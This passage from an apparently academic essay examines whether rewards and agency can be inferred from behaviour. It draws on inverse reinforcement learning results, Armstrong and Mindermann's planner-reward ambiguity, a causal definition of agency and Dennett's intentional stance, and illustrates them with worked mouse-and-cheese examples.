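where "new" marks the quantities that belong to the second environment. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. The exact condition is that, once the logarithms are removed, the equation has no solution in which both v and v_new vary from state to state.

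Rewiring the "stay" and "switch" buttons in the two-state world is a big enough change to rule out two of the three rewards that fitted the original behaviour. Suppose the system still moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.8 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.8, so it now usually presses "stay" in state 1 and "switch" in state 2. In every solution to the four equations, the value of state 2 is then 1.54 higher than that of state 1 in both environments. The reward is also 1.54 higher in state 2, whichever button the system presses, so the remaining reward is the one that depends on the state alone.

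In this small world, changing only the discount factor would have the same effect, though it may not be enough in other worlds. If all actions led to the same next states in both environments, the second environment would not resolve the ambiguity.

A second environment can also show that no reward fits. If the system pressed "stay" with probability 0.8 in both states after the rewiring, the four equations would contradict one another. Behaviour in a single environment can never rule out every reward, because the logarithm of the policy always fits. With a second environment, saying that the system has a reward becomes a claim that its behaviour could contradict.

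Whether assuming a shared reward rules out any behaviour depends on which variables the reward can depend on. Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, then pressing "stay" and remaining in state 1 can have a different reward from pressing "stay" and moving to state 2. After the rewiring, no transition occurs in both environments, so the rewards in one don't constrain the rewards in the other, and any pair of noisy policies fits some shared reward function.

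Cao and colleagues need fewer environments than Amin and Singh, and they also recover the unit of reward, because the amount of noise fixes it. They caution that the equations may be close to degenerate when the environments are too similar, and small errors in the estimated policies then become large errors in the reward. Rawat and Rust call the chance to run such experiments on people a luxury. They also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies both their discount factors and their rewards.

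### Adding rewards that the observer knows

Sometimes the observer knows part of what a person is pursuing. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who does many tasks. Each task has its own reward R, which the observer knows, and the person also has a private reward θ that is the same in every task. The person maximises the sum R + θ. For a driver, R might reward completing a parallel park, while θ covers courtesy, such as leaving the neighbouring cars room to get out.

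This removes part of the representational ambiguity, because doubling θ now changes the weight of courtesy relative to parking. Amin and colleagues prove that two private rewards have the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant.

Because the reward R is known, behaviour can also rule out a constant θ. A driver with a constant θ would pursue only the reward for parking, so a driver who gives up some of that reward to leave the neighbours room must have a non-constant θ. This assumes that the driver values R, and at a known rate, so the model doesn't cover a driver who is indifferent to everything, including R.

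If the observer can choose the tasks, the search is simpler than Amin and Singh's. Each state offers a choice between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0, and the observer varies R in each state until the person's choice changes. The observer doesn't need to find the best and worst states first, so the number of demonstrations grows with log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states.

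Usually tasks arrive in an order that nobody has designed. Amin and colleagues model this with an assistant that proposes a policy for each task. The person steps in, by demonstrating an optimal policy, only when the proposal falls short by more than ε. The assistant keeps a region of candidates for θ, shaped like an ellipsoid, and acts as though the centre of the region were correct. Each correction cuts the region through its centre. With d unknown reward values between −1 and 1, the assistant makes at most

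2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which for ten values and a tolerance of 0.1 is about 1,065. They also show that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

The assistant can make few mistakes without having identified θ. If the same task comes up every day, the assistant can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while θ remains as ambiguous as it was after one observation. Amin and colleagues show that the centre of the region is guaranteed to lie within ε of θ only when no possible task could produce another mistake.

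### Demonstrators who make mistakes

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the system turns rewards into behaviour, whether by strict optimisation or by noisy choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption for several people who have the same reward but may all act suboptimally. The observer assumes an upper limit on how much expected reward each person loses compared with the best policy, then keeps every reward under which nobody exceeds their limit.

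If someone with a limit of 0.1 chooses a certain outcome over a gamble, the choice shows only that x is at least p − 0.1. This is less informative than the same choice by a perfect maximiser, but demonstrators with different weaknesses can rule out different rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that a sufficiently varied group can recover the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator, even if nobody in the group is close to optimal. Their proof requires demonstrators whose actual losses come close to their declared limits, because a limit far above the actual loss rules out few rewards.

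The constant reward cannot be ruled out here either, because nobody can lose anything under it. The observer sets the limits on loss, and if they set a limit of 0.1 for someone who actually loses 0.3, the method may discard that person's true reward. Kim and colleagues assume this does not happen.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about their rationality. They model the person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes any reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy and the environment, so further observation cannot help.

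Every reward then fits every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. Some of the planner-reward pairs that fit are quite natural, as shown by the system that gambles whenever p is above 0.3. The table gives rewards for the worst, middle and best outcomes, except in the last row.

| Planner | Reward | What would be good for the system |
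|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest expected reward | 0, 0.3, 1 | The best outcome |
| Takes the option with the lowest expected reward | 0, −0.3, −1 | The worst outcome |
| Ignores the reward and gambles when p is above 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the choice it in fact makes, 0 for any other | To go on choosing as it does |

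The planner in the second row follows the minimising rule that Hammond and colleagues mention as a possible rationality relation. The third row repeats the constant reward, with a planner that specifies how the indifferent system chooses. The last row contains the utility that rewards the act itself.

Observing the system in more environments cannot distinguish these pairs. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so the first two rows predict the same behaviour in every environment. The planner that ignores its reward can follow whatever rule the system follows in each environment, and the reward for the act itself can be set to match the system's behaviour there. Amin and Singh's procedure finds x = 0.3 because it assumes the planner in the first row.

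The choice of pair matters most to someone who wants to help. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about an assistant that does not know which reward to maximise. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half of the largest loss that any policy could incur under any reward. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without a further premise.

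The choice also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a drug makes someone buy things they would otherwise refuse. The person's full policy includes what they do under the drug. One planner-reward pair that fits this policy has a planner that is always rational and a reward that favours these purchases whenever the drug is present. In another, the reward never changes and the drug disables the planner. The drug makes the person act against their own preferences only on the second account, yet both accounts imply the same behaviour in all circumstances.

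### Why simplicity does not select the reasonable pair

Scientists often face several hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would help. They measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

A program that contains the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour can apply the planner to the reward to obtain the policy. One more short instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores its reward, which can then be zero. A different short instruction turns the policy into a reward of 1 for the observed act and 0 for any other, and the matching planner only has to pick the act with the highest reward. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.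 Similarly, one can turn any pair into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back.

These results hold for any programming language that can express the extra steps briefly. Someone could devise a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the favoured pair, but that would build the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity misleads also requires the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about rationality, to be considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but present it as a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for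 wine. A reasonable pair would have to state its size for each product. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and individuals change their minds about which choices are rational in well-known puzzles. Finally, after centuries of study, nobody has found a simple rule that derives a person's preferences from their behaviour.

These considerations show that the reasonable pair is complex, but the argument works only if it is more complex than the shortest description of the policy. Human behaviour is also extremely complicated. If people really do produce it by pursuing goals with imperfect planning, then describing the goals and the planning may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not rule this out. Similarly, physicists find simplicity useful even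 though one could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event in order.

The best answer to this objection is that the reasonable pair determines both what the person does and how large each mistake is, so its shortest description must be long enough to generate both. That description can be about as short as one of the behaviour alone only if a short program can work out the mistakes from the behaviour. No such program is known, which makes the conjecture plausible. But the search has been informal, so the failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

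The result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair is as short as any other, simplicity gives no clear reason to think that a person wants R rather than −R. An instruction to pick the smallest number is no longer than an instruction to pick the largest, and reversing the signs in a list of numbers hardly changes its length. Someone could therefore write either pair directly, without a double negation. If the opposite pair did need two additional minus signs, and these added ten bits, an observer who halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit would consider the reasonable pair about a thousand times as probable.

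Other measures of simplicity do little better. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs as fast as the policy does. It may penalise the reward for the act itself, because the planner paired with that reward has to consult the policy once for every available action. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the degenerate pairs in the table. But dividing the states into two groups and using one degenerate pair in each meets this requirement, because it spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

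### Assumptions that behaviour does not supply

People attribute goals and mistakes to one another all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to err, and that neither observation nor a preference for simplicity supplies these assumptions. They call them normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

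The process that produces the behaviour is one source of further evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. For this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

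If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was high, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was low. But the reader would have to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and a human brain has no labels to read. An observer could instead wait for a hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. If she calls only when she can win, most people would conclude that she wants money. They would be assuming that she acts on what she knows to get what she wants, which is the assumption in question.

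Most researchers still assume some model of behaviour and try to make it more realistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes several attempts. Evans and colleagues (2016) allow for people who discount hyperbolically, which fits human choices better than a fixed discount factor. Singh and colleagues (2018) allow for different attitudes to risk. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, rather than inferring both from the same data as in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, but met significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

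## Why every variable counts as a best-responding agent

Researchers who infer rewards start with a system already regarded as an agent, such as a driver, and try to work out what it wants. With a causal model, one can first ask whether something is an agent at all. The mouse's world contains an icy floor, a distribution of cheese and a mouse, and one can ask whether each behaves as a maximiser of something would. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of agency, this question has an exact answer, which is yes for all three unless one adds further conditions.

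### What the definition requires

A utility function U, in this sense, assigns a number to every combination of values of the object variables. It usually depends on only one of these variables, though it can depend on several, and it cannot depend on the mechanism variables. The mouse's utility can therefore depend on which way it goes and where it ends up, but not on how icy the floor is or the probability that it goes right.

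Write R(c) for the policies, at least one, that a rationality relation R permits in setting c to an agent with utility U. ("Policy" here covers the mechanism of whichever variable is under study, including the iciness of the floor.) Write F(c) for the policy that the variable in fact has in that setting. The variable responds rationally to U if

F(c) ∈ R(c) for every setting c.

Under the best-response relation, R(c) contains exactly the policies s that maximise E_{s,c}[U], the expected utility when the variable follows s and the other mechanisms are as c specifies. A mechanism variable is an agent only relative to a relation R and a utility U, and it counts as one if it responds rationally to U under R.

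In the causal games of Hammond and colleagues, the modeller chooses in advance which variables are decisions, and only those have a rationality relation. Jørgensen and colleagues instead give every mechanism variable a function F and use the relation only to test F, so one can ask whether the floor, as well as the mouse, counts as a best-responding agent.

The condition must hold in every setting, so meeting it by chance in one setting is not enough. The stone that blocks a pipe is not an agent relative to best response and the utility of reducing the flow, because in a wider pipe a larger stone would reduce the flow more.

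Whether a choice counts as rational can also depend on the rationality relation used. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two players receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and 0 if they choose differently. Suppose player A always chooses option 1, and an intervention makes player B choose option 0. A's choice is then not a best response, because switching to option 0 would raise the payoff from 0 to 1. But the same choice is rational if A is a first mover, meaning a player who assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because A then expects 2 from option 1 and only 1 from option 0.

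### Why utility is a function and not a variable

Jørgensen and colleagues leave utility out of the causal graph because it is computed from the facts an agent cares about, not caused by them. For this distinction they cite *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024), which calculates the calories in a dish as 4C + 9F + 4P, where C, F and P are the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein. A dish with 50 grams of carbohydrate, 20 of fat and 10 of protein has 420 calories. If the calories were an effect of the nutrients, someone could intervene to set the calories to 500 without changing the nutrients, which is impossible. Xia and Bareinboim therefore replace the three nutrients with a single variable for calories instead of adding it to the graph as their effect.

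The two agents who disagree about bicycles create the same problem. With both utilities in the graph, the model would allow an intervention that gives one agent the utility of a world with 10 bicycles and the other the utility of a world with 5. The graph therefore fails the general standard proposed in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), which judges a choice of variables by whether the resulting equations mislead people about observations and interventions.

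This is a convention, though, and Jørgensen and colleagues depart from it when they analyse an actor-critic system, a learning program in which one part predicts rewards and another uses those predictions to choose actions. There they draw the utilities as variables, to match an earlier treatment by Kenton and colleagues. To avoid impossible combinations, they give each utility variable's mechanism only one possible value, so the way the utility is computed cannot change.

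Treating utility as a function makes it very easy to find agents, because any function can be paired with any mechanism, even a constant function. If utility is instead drawn as a variable, the modeller has to decide what affects it and where it belongs in the graph.

### The proof

Suppose that U(v) = k for every combination v of values of the object variables. Take any variable, any setting c and any policy s that the variable could have. Then

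E_{s,c}[U] = Σ P_{s,c}(v) · k = k,

where the sum runs over all combinations v, because probabilities add up to 1. Every policy has the same expected utility, so every policy maximises it, and R(c) contains all of them. F(c) is one of these policies, whatever it is. Since c could be any setting, F(c) is in R(c) for every setting, and the variable is an agent relative to best response and constant utility.

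The proof assumes nothing about what the variable describes or how it behaves, so it applies to both the mouse and the floor. It would also apply to a mouse whose policy changed between settings with no discernible pattern. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also differs between settings.

The problem would remain even if constant functions were banned. Suppose the utility is 1 if the cheese is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. This is still a function of the object variables, because the cheese is on the right exactly when the mouse ends up on the right and gets it, or ends up on the left and does not. The mouse cannot move the cheese, so the expected utility is q whatever the mouse does, and every policy is again a best response in every setting. The same is true of any utility that depends only on things the variable under study does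 not affect.

As with constant rewards, the result depends on how the agent chooses among equally good policies. Kenton and colleagues assume that it always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference. With constant utility, such an agent would have the same policy in every setting, so constant utility would fit a mouse that never adapts but not one that does.

### From unknown goals to unknown agents

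Jørgensen and colleagues relate their observation to the finding that behaviour does not identify rewards. The two correspond closely, with the setting in place of the environment and constant utility in place of the constant reward. Constant utility fits even though the function F gives the variable's policy in every possible setting, which is more information than Amin and Singh's observer could collect.

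*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, for any behaviour satisfying seven axioms, some reward function makes that behaviour the solution to a Markov decision process, and concludes that inverse reinforcement learning is solvable in theory. That conclusion is reasonable if the system has preferences and the task is to represent them. But the existence of a fitting utility function cannot show whether the system has preferences, because such a function exists either way.

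Amin and Singh set constant utility aside by appealing to a prior belief that the system has goals. Someone who wants to find out whether a variable is an agent cannot do this, because it would assume the answer.

A causal model also has more candidate agents than a study of drivers, which treats the roads only as part of the environment. In a causal model, each mechanism variable can be treated as the possible agent, with the others as its environment. The floor is therefore a candidate too, and the mouse is part of its environment. If constant utility functions are allowed, the mouse example contains three agents.

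### Rewarding the act itself

Every policy is a best response under a constant utility, but for some variables a different utility makes the variable's actual policy the only best response. Suppose a variable S depends on its direct causes through a deterministic rule, S = f(causes), which is the same in every setting. Let the utility be 1 when S = f(causes) and 0 otherwise. Following f gives an expected utility of 1 in every setting, and any policy that sometimes departs from f gives less. So f is the unique best response, apart from what it prescribes in circumstances that never arise. By the same reasoning, a stone counts as an agent if the utility is 1 when it is exactly the size it is and 0 otherwise.

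*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a similar construction for Markov decision processes. For any policy, it defines a reward of 0 for each action the policy sometimes takes in a state and −1 for every other action. The policy is optimal for this reward, and if the policy is deterministic, no other policy is optimal.

The construction achieves less for random policies. Take a mouse that goes right with probability 0.7 in every setting. If going right has expected utility a and going left has expected utility b, then a mouse that goes right with probability r has expected utility

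ra + (1 − r)b,

which is a straight line in r. A straight line can reach its maximum between 0 and 1 only if it is flat, so a must equal b, and then every other value of r is just as good. A random choice between left and right is thus a best response only for a mouse that is indifferent between them. The reward from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* illustrates this, because the mouse sometimes takes both actions, so both have a reward of 0 and the reward is constant. A utility of −(r − 0.7)² would make 0.7 the unique best choice, but it depends on the mouse's policy, which is a mechanism variable, so the definition excludes it.

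A utility function that assigns 1 to one particular act also doesn't fit a mouse that goes right in some settings and left in others. Armstrong and Mindermann could choose the rewarded act separately for each environment, but here a single utility function has to fit every setting, and it cannot depend directly on which setting holds.

### The mouse in four settings

Suppose p, the chance that the mouse does not slip, is either 0.75 or 0.25, and q, the chance that the cheese is on the right, is either 0.9 or 0.1. A cheese-seeking mouse maximises its chance of getting the cheese. A clockwork mouse has a spring that drives it to the right whatever p and q are.

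| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Cheese-seeking mouse | Clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |

When p is 0.25, the mouse usually slips to the opposite square, so the cheese-seeking mouse aims away from where the cheese probably is.

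The next table tests six utility functions against both mice. Apart from the constant one, each equals 1 if the stated condition holds and 0 otherwise. The best responses are in the same order as the settings above.

| Utility | Best responses | Fits the cheese-seeking mouse | Fits the clockwork mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse gets the cheese | right, left, left, right | yes | no |
| The mouse does not get the cheese | left, right, right, left | no | no |
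| The mouse ends up on the right | right, left, right, left | no | no |
| The mouse chooses to go right | right, right, right, right | no | yes |
| The cheese is on the right | either, in all four | yes | yes |
| Constant | either, in all four | yes | yes |

In the first setting, both mice go right, so each might want to get the cheese, to end up on the right-hand square or simply to go right. In the second, the cheese-seeking mouse goes left, which excludes the utility of going right. In the third, the floor is less slippery and the cheese is probably on the left. This mouse goes left again, which excludes the utility of ending up on the right. For the clockwork mouse, the second setting is enough to exclude both the cheese and the right-hand square. The last two utilities in the table remain possible for both mice, and no further setting could exclude them.

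Mixed goals can also fit. Suppose a mouse gets 1 for the cheese and an extra b for going right, where b is at least 0. In each of the four settings, one direction gives a 0.4 higher chance of cheese than the other. The best responses are therefore those of the cheese-seeking mouse if b is below 0.4, and those of the clockwork mouse if b is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, left and right are equally good in the second and third settings, so the same utility fits both mice.

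These four settings therefore don't rule out that the clockwork mouse likes cheese. In another setting, where the mouse never slips and the cheese is certain to be on the left, going left gives 1 and going right gives b. The clockwork mouse still goes right, so b must be at least 1. With a bonus that large, the mixed utility fits the clockwork mouse in every setting of p and q, because the cheese can never make a difference of more than 1.

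### Relations that permit too much

The clockwork mouse fails to count as a cheese-seeker only because the relation is best response. Jørgensen and colleagues allow other relations, and their general definition does not require the relation to depend on the utility. A relation that permits every policy in every setting therefore qualifies. Under it, every variable responds rationally to every utility, so the clockwork mouse is an agent that wants the cheese and also an agent that wants to avoid it. One could also tailor a relation to a variable by permitting, in each setting, only the policy that the variable has there, which would be the causal counterpart of a planner that returns the same policy whatever the reward.

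Few people would seriously propose such relations, but a reasonable relation can permit almost everything. Hammond and colleagues note that an agent with limited computing power may settle for a policy that is good enough. A relation can express this by permitting every policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest the same for learning programs that only approximate a best response.

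The larger ε is, the more behaviour this relation permits. In the four settings, the best policy gives the mouse a 0.70 chance of the cheese, and tossing a coin gives it a 0.50 chance. With ε = 0.1, neither the coin-tossing mouse nor the clockwork mouse counts as a cheese-seeker. With ε = 0.2, the coin-tossing mouse does. With ε = 0.4, so do the clockwork mouse and a mouse that always makes the choice less likely to get the cheese, because going the wrong way still leaves a 0.30 chance of getting it.

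## Whether an attribution that fits every behaviour says anything

With a tolerance of ε = 0.4, every mouse in the four settings counts as a cheese-seeker. A constant utility function fits every policy even with zero tolerance, because every policy is an exact best response under it. The natural objection is that a description that fits every behaviour is uninformative.

1. A hypothesis about a system predicts something only if it excludes something the system could have done.
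2. Under exact best response, constant utility excludes no policy in any setting.
3. So calling a variable an agent with constant utility predicts nothing about it.
4. If the purpose of calling things agents is to predict what they do, constant utility gives no reason to call anything an agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues accept the third step. They observe that modelling something as an optimiser of a constant utility makes no false predictions, but no "non-vacuous" ones either. Both are true because the model rules out no behaviour.

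The first premise needs a small correction, because a hypothesis can also predict by giving probabilities. The hypothesis that a coin is fair excludes no sequence of heads and tails, but it predicts that about half of a long run of tosses will be heads. Constant utility doesn't predict in this way either, because the best-response relation lists the permitted policies without making any of them more likely than the others.

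The second premise follows from the proof for constant utility, provided the relation is exact best response. The fourth step is more contentious because it depends on what attributing agency is for.

### Dennett's lectern

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance. One treats an object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that an object really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues take a similar view of groups, counting a group as an agent when one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

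Dennett himself raises the worry that if fitting a thing's behaviour were enough to make it an agent, everything would be one. One could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that treating the lectern this way gives us no predictive power we did not already have, because we knew it would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

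The method is useful in chess. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. Someone who assumes that their opponent wants to win can ignore the rest, even without knowing which of the remaining moves the opponent will play.

Constant utility is compatible with anything the lectern might do, whereas a desire to stay put rules out its leaving the room, though we already knew it would not leave. Both attributions fail Dennett's criterion, but the first premise of the argument above applies only to constant utility.

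One objection to Dennett is that predictive power depends on who is predicting. He credits Robert Nozick with a version in which Martians can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. The Martians gain nothing by attributing goals to us, so perhaps from their point of view we have none. Dennett replies that they would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers. But countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires can see what those movements have in common. On this view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

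It is debatable whether this reply fully answers the objection, but it cannot make an attribution of constant utility informative. A broker with constant utility might place the order, cancel it or do anything else, so the attribution describes no pattern that the Martians could miss.

### "Some utility fits" and "this utility fits"

This does not count against the claim that the mouse wants the cheese, because that claim implies a particular choice in each of the four settings and is false of the clockwork mouse.

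The claim that the mouse maximises some unspecified utility is quite different. It is true if any utility fits the mouse's behaviour, and a constant utility always does. People can easily confuse the two claims because both may be worded as "the mouse is a utility maximiser". The weaker claim is informative only if we restrict which utilities count, and how informative it is depends on the restriction.

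### Counting the permitted patterns

The four settings are small enough to measure this exactly. The counts below are calculated from the mouse example and are not a published result.

A mouse that never randomises goes either left or right in each of the four settings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of response. A constant utility function fits all 16 because it makes left and right equally good. We can exclude it, and any other utility function that produces ties, by requiring a unique best response in every setting. The number of patterns that the remaining functions can fit then depends on what they are allowed to take as inputs.

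| The utility may depend on | Patterns it can explain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese (U) | right, left, left, right; and the reverse | 2 |
| Its position and whether it gets the cheese (X and U) | the two above; right, left, right, left; and the reverse | 4 |
| Its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese (D, X and U) | every pattern | 16 |

For the first row, suppose that getting the cheese is worth k more than not getting it. Going right rather than left changes the chance of getting it by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0.4 in the four settings. Multiplying these numbers by k gives the advantage of going right. Only the sign of k affects which choice is best, so there are two patterns of best choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a similar mouse in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They note that there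 are effectively only three utilities over the cheese, which favour getting it, favour not getting it, or are indifferent.

In the second row, the utility can also take account of where the cheese is, because the mouse's position and its success together reveal this. Let a be the gain from ending up on the right instead of the left when the cheese is on the right, and let b be the same gain when the cheese is on the left. On average, ending up on the right is then worth qa + (1 − q)b more than ending up on the left. Choosing right raises the chance of ending up there from 1 − p to p, so the advantage of choosing right is

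(2p − 1)[qa + (1 − q)b].

The bracket does not depend on p, so changing p from 0.75 to 0.25 always reverses the best choice. The mouse's choice must therefore differ between the first and second settings, and between the third and fourth. The bracket can be positive or negative at q = 0.9 and, independently, at q = 0.1, which gives four patterns.

For the third row, consider four simple utilities, each worth 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

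| Condition | Advantage of going right in the four settings |
|---|---|
| The mouse chooses right | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| It ends up on the right | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| It chooses the side where the cheese is | 0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 |
| It gets the cheese | 0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.4 |

If we add these with weights 1, 2, 1.25 and 2.5, the advantage of going right is 4 in the first setting and zero in the other three. Reversing the signs of two of the last three weights moves the advantage to a different setting. We can combine such sums to make either choice best in each setting, independently of the others, so all 16 patterns are possible.

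For example, suppose a mouse goes right in the first three settings and left in the fourth. It behaves exactly like a mouse that gets 4 points for choosing right, 8 for ending up on the right and 5 for choosing the side where the cheese is, and loses 10 for getting the cheese. Going right then earns 8 points more than going left in each of the first three settings, and 8 points less in the fourth. This utility is not constant and has no ties, but nobody would have thought of it before seeing what the mouse did.

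### Three values of p

Once utilities may depend on the act, any behaviour in these four settings has an informative explanation, but only because there are so few settings. The third row therefore doesn't show that this holds in general.

Fix q at any value and let p be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose that a mouse goes right at 0.2, left at 0.5 and right again at 0.8. For any utility that depends on D, X and U, the expected utility of each choice is a straight line in p, because p only sets the weights of the two squares where the mouse may end up. The advantage of going right, written A(p), is the difference between two straight lines, so it is a straight line as well. Since 0.5 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8,

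A(0.5) = ½[A(0.2) + A(0.8)].

For the mouse's choices to be best responses, A(0.2) and A(0.8) must be at least zero and A(0.5) must be at most zero. Since A(0.5) is the average of A(0.2) and A(0.8), all three must be zero. The mouse is therefore indifferent between left and right at all three values of p under every utility function that fits its choices. Like the counts, this calculation is new.

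A utility without ties can explain six of the eight possible patterns over these three values, all except right-left-right and left-right-left. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the best choice can switch at most once as p increases. With ten values of p, that leaves 20 patterns out of 1,024. So if constant utility and ties are excluded, even the claim that the mouse maximises some utility becomes informative once there are enough values of p.

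This works because the utility cannot depend on p itself. Suppose the mouse could read p from a dial before choosing, and the reading were one of the object variables. A utility could then reward going right when the dial shows 0.2 or 0.8 and going left when it shows 0.5, which would explain the excluded pattern without relying on ties.

### Utilities that restate the policy

The argument from vacuity does not apply to a utility that rewards the act itself, because such a utility rules out some behaviour. "The clockwork mouse wants to go right" permits one pattern of behaviour out of 16, as does "the cheese-seeking mouse wants the cheese". But the claim about the clockwork mouse seems to add nothing to "the clockwork mouse goes right".

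These attributions differ in how many observations we need to choose the utility and how many are left to test it. If the utility may depend only on the cheese, the mouse's choice in one setting determines its choices in the other three. A mouse that tossed a coin each time would pass those three tests with probability 1/8. If the utility may also depend on position, we need one observation at each value of q, which leaves two tests. If it may depend on the act as well, we need all four observations and have no tests left. We are then choosing the desires after seeing the behaviour, as Dennett did with the lectern.

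The goal of getting the cheese does more than restate the mouse's behaviour, because it also implies what the mouse will do when it has a new option. The rule "go right when p and q are on the same side of 0.5, and left otherwise" gives the same answers as the goal in all four settings, without mentioning a goal. But suppose a tunnel opens that always leads to the right-hand square. In the first setting, the tunnel gives a 0.90 chance of the cheese, compared with 0.70 for walking right. The goal implies that the mouse will take the tunnel, whereas the rule covers only left and right. A utility for going right doesn't cover the tunnel either, unless we decide that taking it counts as going right.

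MacDermott and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they designed a score for how well a goal predicts behaviour. If the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking the actions it takes. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little. They argue that any measure of goal-directedness has to deal with utility functions that "overfit" one policy. To do this, they let the analyst restrict the utility functions to a set of variables that leaves out the system's actions, and they mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

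However, a rule that utilities may not depend on actions would misdescribe people who dance because they like dancing. The rule makes attributions easier to test, but that is not evidence that no agent values its own actions.

### What if the system really is indifferent?

The most direct objection to the argument from vacuity is that a constant utility function might correctly describe the system. The system could have preferences, but none about anything in the model. It would then be odd to reject the correct description for predicting nothing.

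The argument is only that behaviour cannot support the attribution. The attribution could still be true, and other evidence could support it, such as knowledge of how someone built the system.

Indifference can also rule out behaviour when combined with an assumption about how the mouse breaks ties. If an indifferent mouse chooses at random, as in the noisy-choice model, indifference excludes all 16 deterministic patterns. If the mouse breaks ties in a fixed order, as Kenton and colleagues assume, indifference excludes all but "always left" and "always right". These predictions differ because they come from the assumption about ties.

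A claim of partial indifference can be tested against behaviour. A shopper who doesn't care which of two brands of flour they buy, but does care about money, will always buy the cheaper one, so a single purchase of the more expensive brand would refute the claim. This test is possible because the shopper's utility still depends on money. Only indifference to everything in the model makes utility constant, and so fits every behaviour.

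### Whether simplicity can choose

Another reply is to choose the simplest utility function that fits the behaviour. If we apply this rule to utilities alone, we would wrongly conclude that every system is indifferent, because hardly any function is simpler than a constant.

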